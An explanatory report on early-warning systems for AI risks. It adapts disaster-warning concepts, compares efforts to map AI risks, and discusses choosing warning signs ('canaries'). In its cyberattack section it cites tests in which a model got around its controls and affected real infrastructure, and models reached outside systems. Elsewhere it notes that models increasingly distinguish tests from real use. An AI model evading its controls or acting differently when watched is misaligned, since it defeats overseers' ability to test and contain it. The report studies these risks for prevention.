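# Early-warning systems for the global risks of AI

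## What is an early-warning system, and why is AI a hard case for one?

An early-warning system detects a danger soon enough for people to reduce the harm. It combines knowledge of the risk, monitoring, a way to deliver warnings, and people ready to respond. Governments run such systems for tsunamis, floods, avalanches and storms. Researchers and officials now want something similar for artificial intelligence (AI), to warn of harms including cyberattacks, help with making biological weapons, and AI systems that escape the control of the people running them. Most of the vocabulary of early warning, and much of the evidence that warnings save lives, come from natural disasters.

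### The four parts of the chain

The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) lists four parts of an early-warning system in its glossary. The first is knowledge of the risk, which comes from collecting data and assessing what could happen and to whom. The second is monitoring the hazard and forecasting its likely consequences. The third is a timely, accurate warning from an official source, clear enough to act on. The fourth is that the people who receive the warning are prepared to respond. UNDRR adds that the parts need coordination, and that if any one fails, the whole system could fail.

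A flood in Nepal shows how that happens. On 26 August 2026, about two square kilometres of rock wall and glacier ice fell from Langtang Lirung, a mountain on the border with China. The debris became a flood that reached Rasuwagadhi, some 22 kilometres downstream, within seven minutes, according to a World Weather Attribution assessment summarised in Hindustan Times' *South Asia's changing water equation*. Nepalese authorities sent more than 600,000 text messages, but only about 38 minutes after the collapse. The Free Press Journal's *Nepal Flood Alert Sent 38 Minutes After Glacier Collapse, Exposing Early-Warning Gaps* (2026) reports that a river station at Syabrubesi had stopped transmitting soon after the flooding began, and that no immediate automatic warning had come from the Tibetan side. By November, the death toll was more than 1,450 and thousands were still missing, according to The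 Straits Times' *Climate crisis is 'outrunning us' as global response lags, UN chief warns* (2026).

The delivery part of the chain worked only in that the messages went out, and they went out late because monitoring had already failed. It is less clear whether anyone could have done better. Experts in The Straits Times' *Disaster experts say Nepal glacier collapse was difficult to predict* (2026) pointed to the remote site and to warning systems designed for slower floods, while The Kathmandu Post's *Nepal sent its disaster alert 38 minutes after the glacier collapse* (2026) described a knowable risk that had gone unmonitored for years. Both can be right, because people could have known that the slope was dangerous even though nobody could have predicted the day of the collapse.

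By November 2026, 136 countries (70 per cent of the total) reported having a system that covers several kinds of hazard, 17 more than in March 2025, according to a report by UNDRR and the World Meteorological Organization cited in Global Issues' *From Japan to Rwanda, early warnings are saving lives* (2026). Disaster mortality is 6.1 times lower in countries with substantial to comprehensive systems than in those with limited to moderate ones, and 3.2 times fewer people are affected. UNDRR's *Global Status of Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems 2025* (2025) put the mortality ratio at nearly six.

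But this ratio comes from comparing countries, and those that can afford good warnings can usually afford sound buildings and hospitals too, so it probably overstates what warnings achieve by themselves. Individual cases show more directly how warnings work. In July 2025, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off Kamchatka, in the far east of Russia, and the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center sent its first messages within ten minutes, according to Global Issues. Japan evacuated about 1.9 million people, and Ecuador moved more than 2,300 out of high-risk parts of the Galápagos hours before the waves arrived.

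### Risk, and what a warning does to it

In everyday speech "hazard" and "risk" mean much the same. Engineers separate them. Sättele, Bründl and Straub (2015), in *Quantifying the effectiveness of early warning systems for natural hazards*, write the risk to one person or object as a product:

risk = *p* × *e* × *v* × *A*

The hazard is a dangerous event or process that occurs with probability *p*. Exposure, *e*, is the probability that a given person or object is in its path. Vulnerability, *v*, is how badly that person or object is harmed if the hazard strikes, and *A* is the value of what could be lost. The total risk, *R*, is the product of these four quantities, summed over every scenario and every person or object exposed. If a warning system reduces the risk to *R*′, its effectiveness is 1 − *R*′/*R*.

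An invented valley of 200 people has a one-in-a-hundred chance of a mudslide each year. Each resident is at home half the time, and a resident who is at home during a mudslide has a 40 per cent chance of dying. The expected toll is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 200, or 0.4 deaths a year. If a siren gets enough people out to cut exposure from 0.5 to 0.1, the toll falls to 0.08, so the siren's effectiveness is 0.8. The siren does not change *p*, the probability of a mudslide. AI may be more hopeful in this respect, because a developer who learns in time that a model is dangerous can decide not to release it, which lowers the probability of the hazard itself.

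The terms apply fairly easily to AI. If criminals use a model to attack hospitals, the attack is the hazard. Hospitals whose systems attackers can reach from the internet are exposed, and those without backups are more vulnerable.

An indicator is something that people measure repeatedly because changes in it carry information about a risk. A threshold is a value or finding, set in advance, that triggers a warning or requires an action. Lead time is the time between the warning and the harm. In the Illgraben, a Swiss catchment where debris flows are common, sensors measure ground vibration and the depth of the flow. When the readings pass a preset level, red lights and audible signals turn on automatically, giving people 5 to 15 minutes of lead time. Lead time depends on location. The Nepalese messages came too late for Rasuwagadhi, but the flood took nearly seven hours to reach Devghat,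 roughly 200 kilometres downriver, where the same messages would have given people about six hours.

Sättele and colleagues class the Illgraben installation as an alarm system, because an alarm tells people about an event already in progress. The Nepalese messages were also alarms by this definition. A warning concerns an event that is imminent or probable, and it includes advice or orders about what to do. At Preonzo, also in Switzerland, instruments tracked an unstable rock face as it crept. When the movement crossed a threshold, the system alerted experts, not the public, and the experts estimated when the slope would fail. There were days to act, and the authorities evacuated the factories below before about 300,000 cubic metres of rock came down in May 2012. A forecast is more general and gives the likelihood of danger for a region over some period. Swiss avalanche experts compile theirs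 at regular intervals from about 160 snow and weather stations, whether or not any reading has crossed a threshold.

For AI, an alarm would be a message telling a company that an AI-assisted break-in is under way. A warning would be a message from testers telling the maintainers of widely used software that a new model can find flaws in it, and what to fix first. A forecast would be a statement that cheap models will probably have the same ability within a year. The earlier kinds of message give recipients more time to act but leave more to their judgement, and recipients who have had many false alarms may stop complying.

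### Why harm from AI crosses borders

The Nepal flood also crossed a border, but it followed a river, and a map shows who lives downstream. Harm from AI can spread between countries in several ways, most of which don't depend on geography.

One way AI risks spread is through ordinary use. A developer who puts a model online can make it, and any flaw it has, available in much of the world on the same day. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably under 10 per cent. Countries with low use are still exposed, because others can use AI against them.

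Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone in any country with suitable hardware can then run a copy, alter it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A thief could spread stolen weights in the same way.

Attacks routinely cross national borders. The attacker may be in one country, the servers running the model in another, and the victims in several more, so no single government sees the whole operation. Bengio and colleagues, citing security analyses by AI companies, report that malicious actors and groups associated with states already use AI tools in cyber operations.

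Shared suppliers create a different kind of link. Banks, hospitals and ministries in many countries depend on the same few companies for AI models and the cloud computing that runs them. If one of these models fails, or an intruder tampers with it, customers with nothing else in common can fail at the same time.

The slowest route is trade. If firms in rich countries hand customer service or routine programming to AI, the people who lose work may live in the countries that used to sell those services, where hardly anyone uses AI. Their governments would see exports fall but would have no AI system on their own territory to inspect.

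### Why AI is hard to monitor

AI changes so quickly that a warning threshold that made sense in spring may be useless by autumn, whereas an unstable rock face stays much the same from one month to the next. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. By December the strongest models often finished software work that would take a skilled person a day or more.

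The hazard also changes after it has been measured. Developers keep refining a model after its initial training, and they can improve its performance further by letting it use more computing power for each answer. A test result therefore describes the model as the testers ran it, which may differ from the model customers use three months later. Bengio and colleagues add that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous capability.

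AI developers also hold much of the evidence. A hydrologist can put a gauge in a river, but the nearest equivalents for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) are developers' internal test results, records of misuse and logs of what the models did. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026), in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, count this imbalance of information between industry and policymakers among the main obstacles to good decisions. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models, but most risk management was still voluntary. Governments are in a position similar to Nepal's, because the danger starts beyond the reach of their own instruments and they depend on others to share what they measure.

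It is also hard to estimate *p*, how often a hazard occurs, because that requires a record of past occurrences. For most of the severe harms that people fear from AI, the record is short or empty, and any data that exist describe older models. Régis and colleagues point out that people may know that advanced AI can help with certain tasks in a cyberattack and still be unable to estimate how much more frequent or severe attacks will become across an economy. More familiar harms, such as fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images made with AI, are well documented as individual cases, but Bengio and colleagues found little systematic data on how common or serious they are.

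Some harms also lack a clear beginning. A flood starts at a particular minute, but a slow rise in fraud would not, and neither would a gradual loss of skill or independent judgement among people who lean on AI. Such harms are ongoing and affect many people a little at a time, so there is no single event to report and no starting point from which to measure lead time. This is less of a problem for some AI risks than for others. A cyberattack has a date, a victim and usually a log file, and the disaster model best fits hazards of that sort.

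### The evidence dilemma

A government facing such a hazard may not have strong enough evidence to justify acting until it is too late to prevent the harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma, because acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave a society open to serious damage.

Waiting is also a decision, and AI spreads in the meantime. Régis and colleagues cite figures from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, showing that the share of firms using AI rose from 8.7 per cent in 2023 to 20.2 per cent in 2025. Some developers have already had to decide whether to wait. In 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. The companies had no proof that the models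 were dangerous, but acted because they could not show that they were safe. This condition is much easier to meet than proof of danger, so acting on it can lead to unnecessary precautions.

The problem is older than AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. He argued that while a technology is young, society can change it easily but does not know enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are plain, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and control has become slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission in the early twentieth century considered the dust thrown up from untarred roads to be the most serious problem with motor cars.

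The two dilemmas differ slightly in the problem that delay causes. For Bengio and colleagues, harm arrives while governments wait for data. For Collingridge, the technology becomes harder to control, which would matter even if the harm were slow. He also had little faith in better forecasts and recommended keeping technologies flexible, so that people could easily correct a mistake once they had found it. His conclusion is a reason not to rely on monitoring alone.

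Régis and colleagues come close to this when they describe a guide for policymakers that three researchers wrote with the support of Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. The researchers advise relying less on predicting probabilities and more on reducing vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm can spread and preserving the capacity to adapt. In the risk formula, a hospital that keeps good backups has lowered *v*, and it benefits whatever *p* turns out to be. This is a stronger argument for giving readiness as much attention as monitoring than for doing without monitoring, because preparation costs money and somebody has to decide which hospitals and which attacks come first.

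Collingridge's remedy fails for published model weights. In his account, control over a technology is lost over years, as the technology becomes established. A developer who publishes weights can lose control of them in an afternoon, and no later correction will bring the copies back. A warning can still change what the developer does if it arrives before publication, but after that it can only help the people at risk prepare.

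## How have the global risks of AI been mapped?

People have to decide which risks are worth monitoring before they can monitor them. Researchers, governments and companies have drawn up dozens of lists of what could go wrong with AI, but most only name the hazards. A full risk map also sets out how each harm could arise, who is exposed and who could respond. The main attempts differ a good deal in how much of this they cover, mostly because their makers had different purposes.

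### A catalogue of catalogues

The longest list is the AI Risk Repository, a public database that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) maintain with colleagues elsewhere. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024, since updated) describes how the team built it. They looked for documents that propose a classification of AI risks. Their search and first round of expert advice turned up 17,288 articles, of which they read 91 in full and kept 43. Later recommendations from experts brought the total to 74 documents. By March 2026 the team had copied 1,725 risks from these documents, keeping as close to the original wording as they could.

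They sorted the entries by cause and by effect. The causal classification covers whether a human or an AI system brings about the harm, whether the harm is intended, and whether it happens before or after the system is deployed. The classification by effect has seven domains, including discrimination, misinformation, malicious use and failures of AI systems, divided into 24 subdomains. A criminal's use of a chatbot to write malware, for example, would count as an intentional harm caused by a human after deployment, in the domain of malicious use.

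A scheme like this was necessary because authors use the same word for different dangers. A "privacy" risk can be a model leaking personal details from its training data, or a government using AI to watch its citizens. The scheme also shows that the individual lists are incomplete, since documents cover 8 of the 24 subdomains on average and none covers more than 20. Only 7 per cent of the documents mention risks from AI systems interacting with one another.

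The figure of 1,725 counts entries, and the same danger can appear many times in different words. A danger that recurs in fifty documents has caught the attention of many authors, but it isn't necessarily likely. Slattery and colleagues did not record how probable or severe each risk is, or how risks affect one another. They also left out documents that weren't in English or that covered a single place or industry, so a harm familiar mainly to one country's hospital regulators could be missing. They have not yet tested whether outsiders would sort new risks the way they did.

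### Two panels of scientists

The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, has a much shorter list. Bengio and colleagues discuss eight risks in the 2026 edition. Four involve malicious use: criminal use of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Two are malfunctions (unreliable systems and loss of control), and two are effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. More than 30 people wrote the report. Nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations commented on drafts, but the writers decided what to include.

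The list is deliberately short. The first edition, in 2025, also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The second covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new United Nations panel. It includes fewer risks than the MIT database but assesses the evidence for each, which the database cannot do.

The UN panel grew out of an advisory body that the Secretary-General set up in 2023. That body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), included a survey of experts on the AI risks that worried them. The survey is now mainly of historical interest because it recorded opinion at one moment, before any of today's leading models existed. The body also proposed a standing scientific panel, and member states agreed on its terms in August 2025 after long negotiations, according to *Four Ways the International Scientific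 Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, an article in The Global Observatory by Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, who had led the body's research.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from every region, who serve in a personal capacity. Its preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026 and the first comprehensive one is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). The findings fall into seven domains:

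- AI science and its likely course
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

This is far wider than the list Bengio and colleagues use, though the panel chose pressing topics and did not try to cover everything. Under its mandate, the panel documents where scientists agree and disagree but does not prescribe policy.

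The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) also lists subjects on which the panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions. Economists do not know whether time saved on individual tasks will produce growth across an economy, or how AI will affect employment. Studies suggest that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop biological agents, but scientists have a poor understanding of how large this risk is and when it could lead to a deliberate pandemic. There is no standard way to measure AI's use of energy, water and minerals over its life cycle. There is also little evidence on the global supply chain, on whether existing rules work, and on how millions of private conversations with AI collectively change a society. This list may be the most useful part of the report for early warning, because nobody can set a sensible threshold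 for something scientists cannot yet measure.

Military AI is missing for a different reason. General Assembly resolution 79/325 confines the panel to the non-military domain, so its members leave out autonomous weapons, which appear in the MIT database, and chemical and biological misuse where it concerns the military. The boundary is awkward for harms that soldiers and criminals can both cause. For example, the panel may study a gang's use of a model to attack a power station, but presumably not a military unit's use of the same model to do the same thing.

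The two scientific reports agree on much, including the evidence dilemma, but they are not independent. Yoshua Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir advised on the first and sit on the UN panel, whose report cites the earlier one. Their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two groups with no members in common.

### A list that companies must work through

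The European Union's list of risks is in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted the code to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act, and signing it is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories.

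That chapter applies to the developers of the most advanced models, who must always consider four risks. As the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines them, they are:

- helping people carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, or cause such accidents
- humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model
- enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
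- manipulating the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers

The list is narrow because the AI Act counts a risk as "systemic" only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, matters to the EU market as a whole and can spread at scale. A biased hiring tool would usually fail the first condition. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. The drafters suggest examples, from major accidents to the concentration of power, but each company draws up that longer list itself.

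The Code goes further than the other three efforts in that its signatories commit to writing scenarios for every risk they identify, as the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* sets out, and to modelling how the harm could come about. To help them, the drafters list 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies and 13 other factors that can contribute to a risk. The other factors include the number of users, the number and motivation of likely attackers, and the vulnerability of whatever the model might affect. A company that did all this properly would have a fairly complete risk map for one model. The public would see little of it, because signatories send their full reports to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries only where managing the risk requires it.

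### What a list leaves out

A list of hazards doesn't show how risk differs between countries, because a hazard is only the *p* in the risk formula and the other terms vary from country to country. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance this year that a criminal group will use AI to attack every hospital it can reach through a flaw in one records program. Two countries have 100 hospitals each. In the first, the group can reach 60 hospitals, but they keep good backups and would each lose two days of service. In the second, it can reach only 20, but each would lose 20 days. The expected loss is 0.3 × 60 × 2 = 36 hospital-days in the first country and 0.3 × 20 × 20 = 120 in the second.

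The example also counts against Fournier-Tombs's passing remark that a country with little AI adoption has little AI risk. Such a country does have little risk of some harms, such as people relying too much on chatbots, but it can still be attacked from abroad.

Parts of a country-by-country map exist. The UN panel reports that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15 per cent, and that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. These findings indicate roughly where hazards originate and where governments would struggle to check a warning themselves. Other researchers have started to map responses. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), by the MIT AI Risk Repository team and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, matches more than 1,000 laws, policies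 and similar documents to the risks they address. However, having a law about a risk does not mean a country can deal with it, and none of this work shows, for example, which hospitals keep backups.

### Who collects the data, and who analyses them

Someone has to gather data in each country to fill in the rest. Fournier-Tombs distinguishes four arrangements that the UN and related bodies already use for other risks.

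| Who collects | Who analyses | Scale | Example | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN | UN | Global | Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Can overlook local conditions |
| UN | UN | National | Classification of food insecurity | Expensive, and many agencies must coordinate |
| National bodies | National bodies, then the UN | National and global | Epidemic monitoring by the World Health Organization | Uneven quality, with late or incomplete reports |
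| UN | National bodies | National and global | The World Bank's climate data portal | Provides data, but not necessarily an assessment |

Early warning for food insecurity is the most appealing model for AI. Analysts place each vulnerable country on a common five-level scale, and crossing a set level can trigger intervention. The scale makes countries comparable and also ties the assessment to a response, which none of the lists of AI risks does.

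A hunger early-warning system would be difficult to copy for AI. Hunger leaves signs where people are hungry, such as failed harvests, high prices and underweight children, and those signs mean much the same thing everywhere. AI risk has no agreed unit, and a country's risk of cyberattack depends partly on models that foreign companies are still training and on software flaws that nobody has found yet. It would be feasible and useful to rate how quickly a country's hospitals repair known flaws on a five-level scale, but a similar scale for "AI risk" would average the chance of a pandemic, the loss of call-centre jobs and the quality of machine translation, and it is unclear what a government should do at level three.

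Fournier-Tombs expects the UN panel to begin with a global assessment and advises it to add national ones over time. The OECD and UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, already run observatories that could gather the national data. Alternatively, a new AI institute in each country could report on its own country. This second option would cost the UN less and draw on local knowledge, but governments would be assessing their own preparations and would be tempted to overrate them.

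The panel's first report only loosely fits the global arrangement. The panel's members review existing research and don't collect their own data. In practice, the data comes from universities, companies and anyone else who publishes, so the panel has nothing to review on questions that nobody has studied.

### Twenty-two indicators of readiness

There is more country-by-country work on the capacity to respond. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses how well 24 countries have prepared for the risks of frontier AI. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and Zeng Yi of Renmin University of China and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge co-lead its programme on AI safety. The writers use 22 "secondary indicators" in six groups:

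- **Institutions:** laws, coordinating bodies, the government's own resources and rules, and technical standards.
- **Technical safety:** research, benchmarks, adversarial testing, and control over how companies deploy AI.
- **Verification:** disclosure, incident reporting, and independent checks.
- **Monitoring and response:** detection of risk signals, registers and audits of AI systems, and emergency response.
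- **Accountability:** division of responsibility, oversight of data and supply chains, permissions for AI agents, and enforcement across borders.
- **Cooperation:** international participation, cross-border notification and exercises, capacity building, and public involvement.

Each indicator is based on yes-or-no questions checked against public sources, and each country gets a grade from S, the highest, through A, B and C to D. For incident reporting, a country earns an A if it has an official reporting channel, a rule requiring someone to use it, and a published record since 2024 of officials receiving or handling a particular case. To earn an S, it must also have a formal way to pass the information on, and must either cover near misses or have responded officially to incidents listed in public databases.

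Sixteen of the 24 countries reached S or A for detecting and monitoring risk signals, but only six did so for incident reporting. At least ten governments therefore have well-developed arrangements for monitoring AI risks but much weaker ones for getting incidents reported to them. Seven countries reached S or A for cross-border notification and joint exercises, and five for control over deployment.

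These grades describe what exists on paper or in published records. An emergency plan that nobody could carry out may score as well as a good one, and a government that publishes little of its work will score worse than one that publishes everything. Only three of the 24 countries have low or lower-middle incomes, so the assessment has the least coverage of the governments most likely to need help. The writers warn against treating it as a ranking. It also excludes military AI and does not measure exposure or vulnerability.

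### One risk mapped in full: AI-assisted cyberattack

AI-assisted cyberattack is a good single risk for showing how the pieces fit together, because all four of the main mapping efforts include it and it follows a fairly clear sequence of steps.

The source of the risk is a model skilled enough at hacking, together with whoever directs it. That would usually be a criminal or a state, but the AI system can also act beyond its instructions. The World Internet Conference cites a 2026 OpenAI test in which a model got around its controls and affected real infrastructure. It also cites Anthropic tests in which models reached outside systems because staff had misconfigured the test environment. A risk map would miss these cases if it included only malicious users, and it could miss harm during testing if it started at a model's release.

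The EU Code breaks the pathway to a cyberattack into finding flaws automatically, writing code to exploit them, using that code in an operation, and scaling up the attack. The attacker must first get hold of a model by paying for access, downloading published weights or stealing unpublished ones. At each step, someone could notice signs of the attack or interrupt it.

| Step | Possible indicators | Who could act |
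|---|---|---|
| The attacker obtains a capable model | Scores on hacking tests; the delay before freely available models match the best ones | Developers, by delaying release, restricting access or closing accounts |
| The model finds a flaw and writes code to exploit it | Serious flaws found in widely used software; time from a flaw's disclosure to the first attack | Software maintainers, by issuing a fix |
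| The attacker breaks into a target | Share of hospitals, banks and utilities with unrepaired systems open to the internet | Owners of those systems, with help from national cyber-response teams |
| The attacker repeats the attack elsewhere | Similar break-ins in several countries within days | Governments and police, by sharing technical details of the attack |

AI models can already do much of the work of a cyberattack. According to research cited by the World Internet Conference, frontier models given explicit instructions have carried out multi-step attacks on their own against practice networks without active defences. In its July 2026 documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI judged that the model still could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target. Stronger models have come out since, so anyone maintaining the map would have to revise this entry every few months.

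Exposure is harder to map. When an organisation is hacked, its customers or patients are exposed too, and shared suppliers widen the exposure. In 2025 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, found that financial firms' generative AI relies on a small number of suppliers of chips, cloud services and models, as the conference's report notes. To map these dependencies, a government would need to know which suppliers each of its essential services relies on. It would also need to know how long each service could manage without them, which is a large part of the service's vulnerability.

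The final part is capacity to respond, for which the conference's indicators can be used directly. The conference matches five of them to criminal misuse, including cyberattack. The results for four appear above. The fifth is adversarial testing of AI systems, for which fewer than 40 per cent of the countries reached S or A. The typical country in the sample would therefore have someone monitoring risk signals, but little power to control how companies deploy a model and no routine for telling its neighbours about an attack. The weakest points come near the beginning and the end of the pathway. A government that can do little about the first step because the developer is abroad has more reason to work on the third, which involves its own hospitals.

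### Local harms and comparable numbers

A global map can hide severe local harm. Between 7 and 9 million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia speak Tigrinya. The UN panel reports that machine translation into Tigrinya has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and told patients they had been given intravenous insecticides when the original said antibiotics. Errors like these could kill people, yet they would hardly change a global average of AI translation quality.

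National-level data can still hide differences within a country. The panel's report includes a world map of how much AI data and how many models are available in each country's languages. Each country's score is that of its best-served native language, so a country where AI handles one language well looks well served even if AI handles its other languages poorly.

Fournier-Tombs argues for comparable numbers, asking how anyone could know that a policy works if risk levels can't be compared from one year to the next. Existing efforts don't reliably allow such comparisons. Bengio and colleagues dropped several topics between their first and second editions, so readers can't follow those topics from 2025 to 2026. The MIT database has grown from about 1,600 risks when Fournier-Tombs wrote to over 1,700 now because the team added more documents, so the increase doesn't show whether the world became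 more dangerous.

Both sides are partly right. Hazards and the basic measures of readiness need common definitions, because a model's ability to find software flaws is the same in Nairobi as in Oslo, and a warning about it should mean the same thing in both. Vulnerability depends on languages, hospitals and habits that local people know best. The third arrangement in Fournier-Tombs's scheme could accommodate both needs if every country reported the same few measures and then added the harms that matter most there. Donors might neglect the local additions because they would not be comparable across countries. But the map would at least include the Tigrinya mistranslations if someone in Eritrea or Ethiopia had the job of collecting them.

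## How are warning signs chosen before anything has happened?

Hydrologists can choose flood indicators by comparing past river readings with past floods and keeping the measurements that changed beforehand. Nobody can do this for a harm that has never occurred, so someone has to work out what would need to become possible before the harm could happen, and then watch for that.

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) sets out a method for choosing warning signs in advance. It calls these signs canaries, after the birds that warned miners of bad air. A canary is a milestone in AI progress that makes many later milestones possible, so reaching it gives early warning of the later ones.

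### From expert opinion to a causal graph

People first choose an event they want to be warned about, and experts then name milestones on the way to it. Cremer and Whittlestone advise asking machine-learning researchers what the methods they use every day cannot do, and asking psychologists which human abilities machines lack. They advise against asking machine-learning researchers directly what must happen before machines match humans, because that lies outside their expertise. Overcoming each limitation then becomes a milestone. For example, if models forget old tasks when they learn new ones, the milestone is a model that can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. Interviews with a small, varied group could come first, followed by a survey of a larger group to check which milestones most experts accept.

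Next, the experts draw a causal graph, in which an arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows further progress on B. A group can choose a stricter meaning, for example that B is impossible without A. Members can draw their own graphs and merge them in a moderated discussion, or draw one together and vote where they disagree.

Finally, the group looks for canaries, or warning signs. One kind has many arrows leading out of it, and another is a bottleneck, the only way to reach something important. The group has to decide how many arrows are enough for the first kind. Cremer and Whittlestone favour a low threshold because they would rather spend a little too much on watching false signs than miss a major change.

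### The two illustrations

The first illustration concerns harm to democracy. Researchers would ask people who run online influence campaigns what holds them back. Cremer and Whittlestone suppose they would answer that voters stop replying once they realise they are talking to a bot. Machine-learning researchers, linguists and evolutionary biologists would then draw a graph of the language skills a more convincing bot needs. Cremer and Whittlestone give sentiment analysis, the automatic recognition of opinion or emotion in text, as an example of a resulting canary. This was a thought experiment, and nobody held the interviews or drew the graph.

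The second illustration concerns "high-level machine intelligence", which they define as AI that performs like an average adult on the cognitive measures that matter for economically relevant work. Here they had real interviews with 25 experts in fields such as computer science and neuroscience, who had described the limits of current methods for an earlier study. Cremer and Whittlestone turned the answers into more than 30 milestones, but drew the arrows themselves. They found three candidate canaries:

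- **Abstract representations:** forming compact, separate concepts and attaching symbols to them. They expected grammar, mathematical reasoning and flexible memory to depend on this.
- **Flexible memory:** storing knowledge so that a system can retrieve it, reuse it and update it.
- **Positing unobservables:** working with things that are not visible in a scene, such as a number or a person's intentions.

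Part of their graph is small enough to work through by hand. With one arrow left out for simplicity, it has six milestones.

| Milestone | Leads directly to | Arrows out | Milestones that follow, directly or indirectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract representations | Flexible memory | 1 | 5 |
| Flexible memory | The four milestones below | 4 | 4 |
| Reinterpreting old information | – | 0 | 0 |
| Learning from changing data | – | 0 | 0 |
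| Continual learning | – | 0 | 0 |
| Coping with long delays between action and reward | – | 0 | 0 |

The arrows have simple justifications. A system cannot revise a stored belief without retrieving it, and if its actions bring rewards only much later, it has to remember what it did. Raw input is too large to store, so memory needs compact representations.

Flexible memory has the most arrows leading out of it, so it is the canary, or warning sign. It is also a bottleneck, because every path from abstract representations to the last four milestones goes through it. Counting indirect effects would instead favor abstract representations, which lead to all five other milestones. They would give an earlier warning, but a vaguer one, because a second milestone must be reached before anything useful follows.

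If an expert points out that a system could cope with delayed rewards by writing notes to a file and rereading them, flexible memory is no longer the only route to that milestone. Something like this has happened since 2021.

### What AI has done since

Sentiment analysis was a poor canary because it gave no useful warning. Companies were already selling it in 2021, and chatbots that could hold a fluent conversation reached the public in late 2022, less than two years after Cremer and Whittlestone's paper. Cremer and Whittlestone were right that conversation was a technical barrier that would soon be overcome, but the other language skills then arrived together in one kind of model. Whether better bots change election results is a separate question.

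Abstract representations are harder to judge. Models now write grammatically, and an OpenAI model won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, a level models have since far exceeded. If grammar and mathematics depend on abstract representations, models must have acquired them at some point, but nobody can say when because there was no agreed test. Positing unobservables has the same problem. People could infer that these canaries had been reached only from what came afterwards, so neither could serve as a warning.

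Flexible memory is easier to track, because researchers have built tests for parts of it. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that a model's knowledge is in its weights, and that training it on new material tends to overwrite what it knew. Deployed models were still largely static in October 2026, according to Google Research's *The sleep framework*. AI agents get around this by keeping notes, files and past conversations outside the model.

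Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, measured how much AI agents benefit from keeping their work on earlier problems. They gave five agents series of related machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. One copy of each agent kept its session and files from problem to problem, while another started afresh every time. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the copies that kept their work led by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline, their average lead was 1.2 points, and they were still ahead for only two of the five agents. The researchers ran most comparisons only once, so the final gap means little, but the early advantage is large.

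Qin and colleagues conclude that keeping experience and using it well are separate abilities. The milestone therefore looked like one ability in 2021 but was at least two, and agents have made more progress on keeping experience than on using it well. Cremer and Whittlestone had expected poorly understood milestones to split in this way.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a set of 120 professional tasks with five levels each, also suggests that AI has only partly reached this canary. The best system passed 47.7 per cent of the levels and finished all five in 23.3 per cent of the tasks. These scores probably understate memory, because an agent that fails one level cannot attempt the next, and some failures must come from the difficulty of the work. But a stronger model may also score better without learning anything along the way, which is why the tasks in *Continual Learning Bench* (2026)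 depend on hidden patterns that a model could not know from its training.

### Do capabilities arrive in a stable order?

Cremer and Whittlestone's method assumes that capabilities arrive in sequence. They support this with examples from engineering and human development, such as the theory that a musical protolanguage came before grammar.

AI capabilities have not followed the order in their graph very closely. Models could hold conversations, win mathematics medals and complete a day's software work before they had a dependable way of learning from experience. Long software projects involve many of the delayed rewards that were supposed to require flexible memory, but external notes seem to have been enough.

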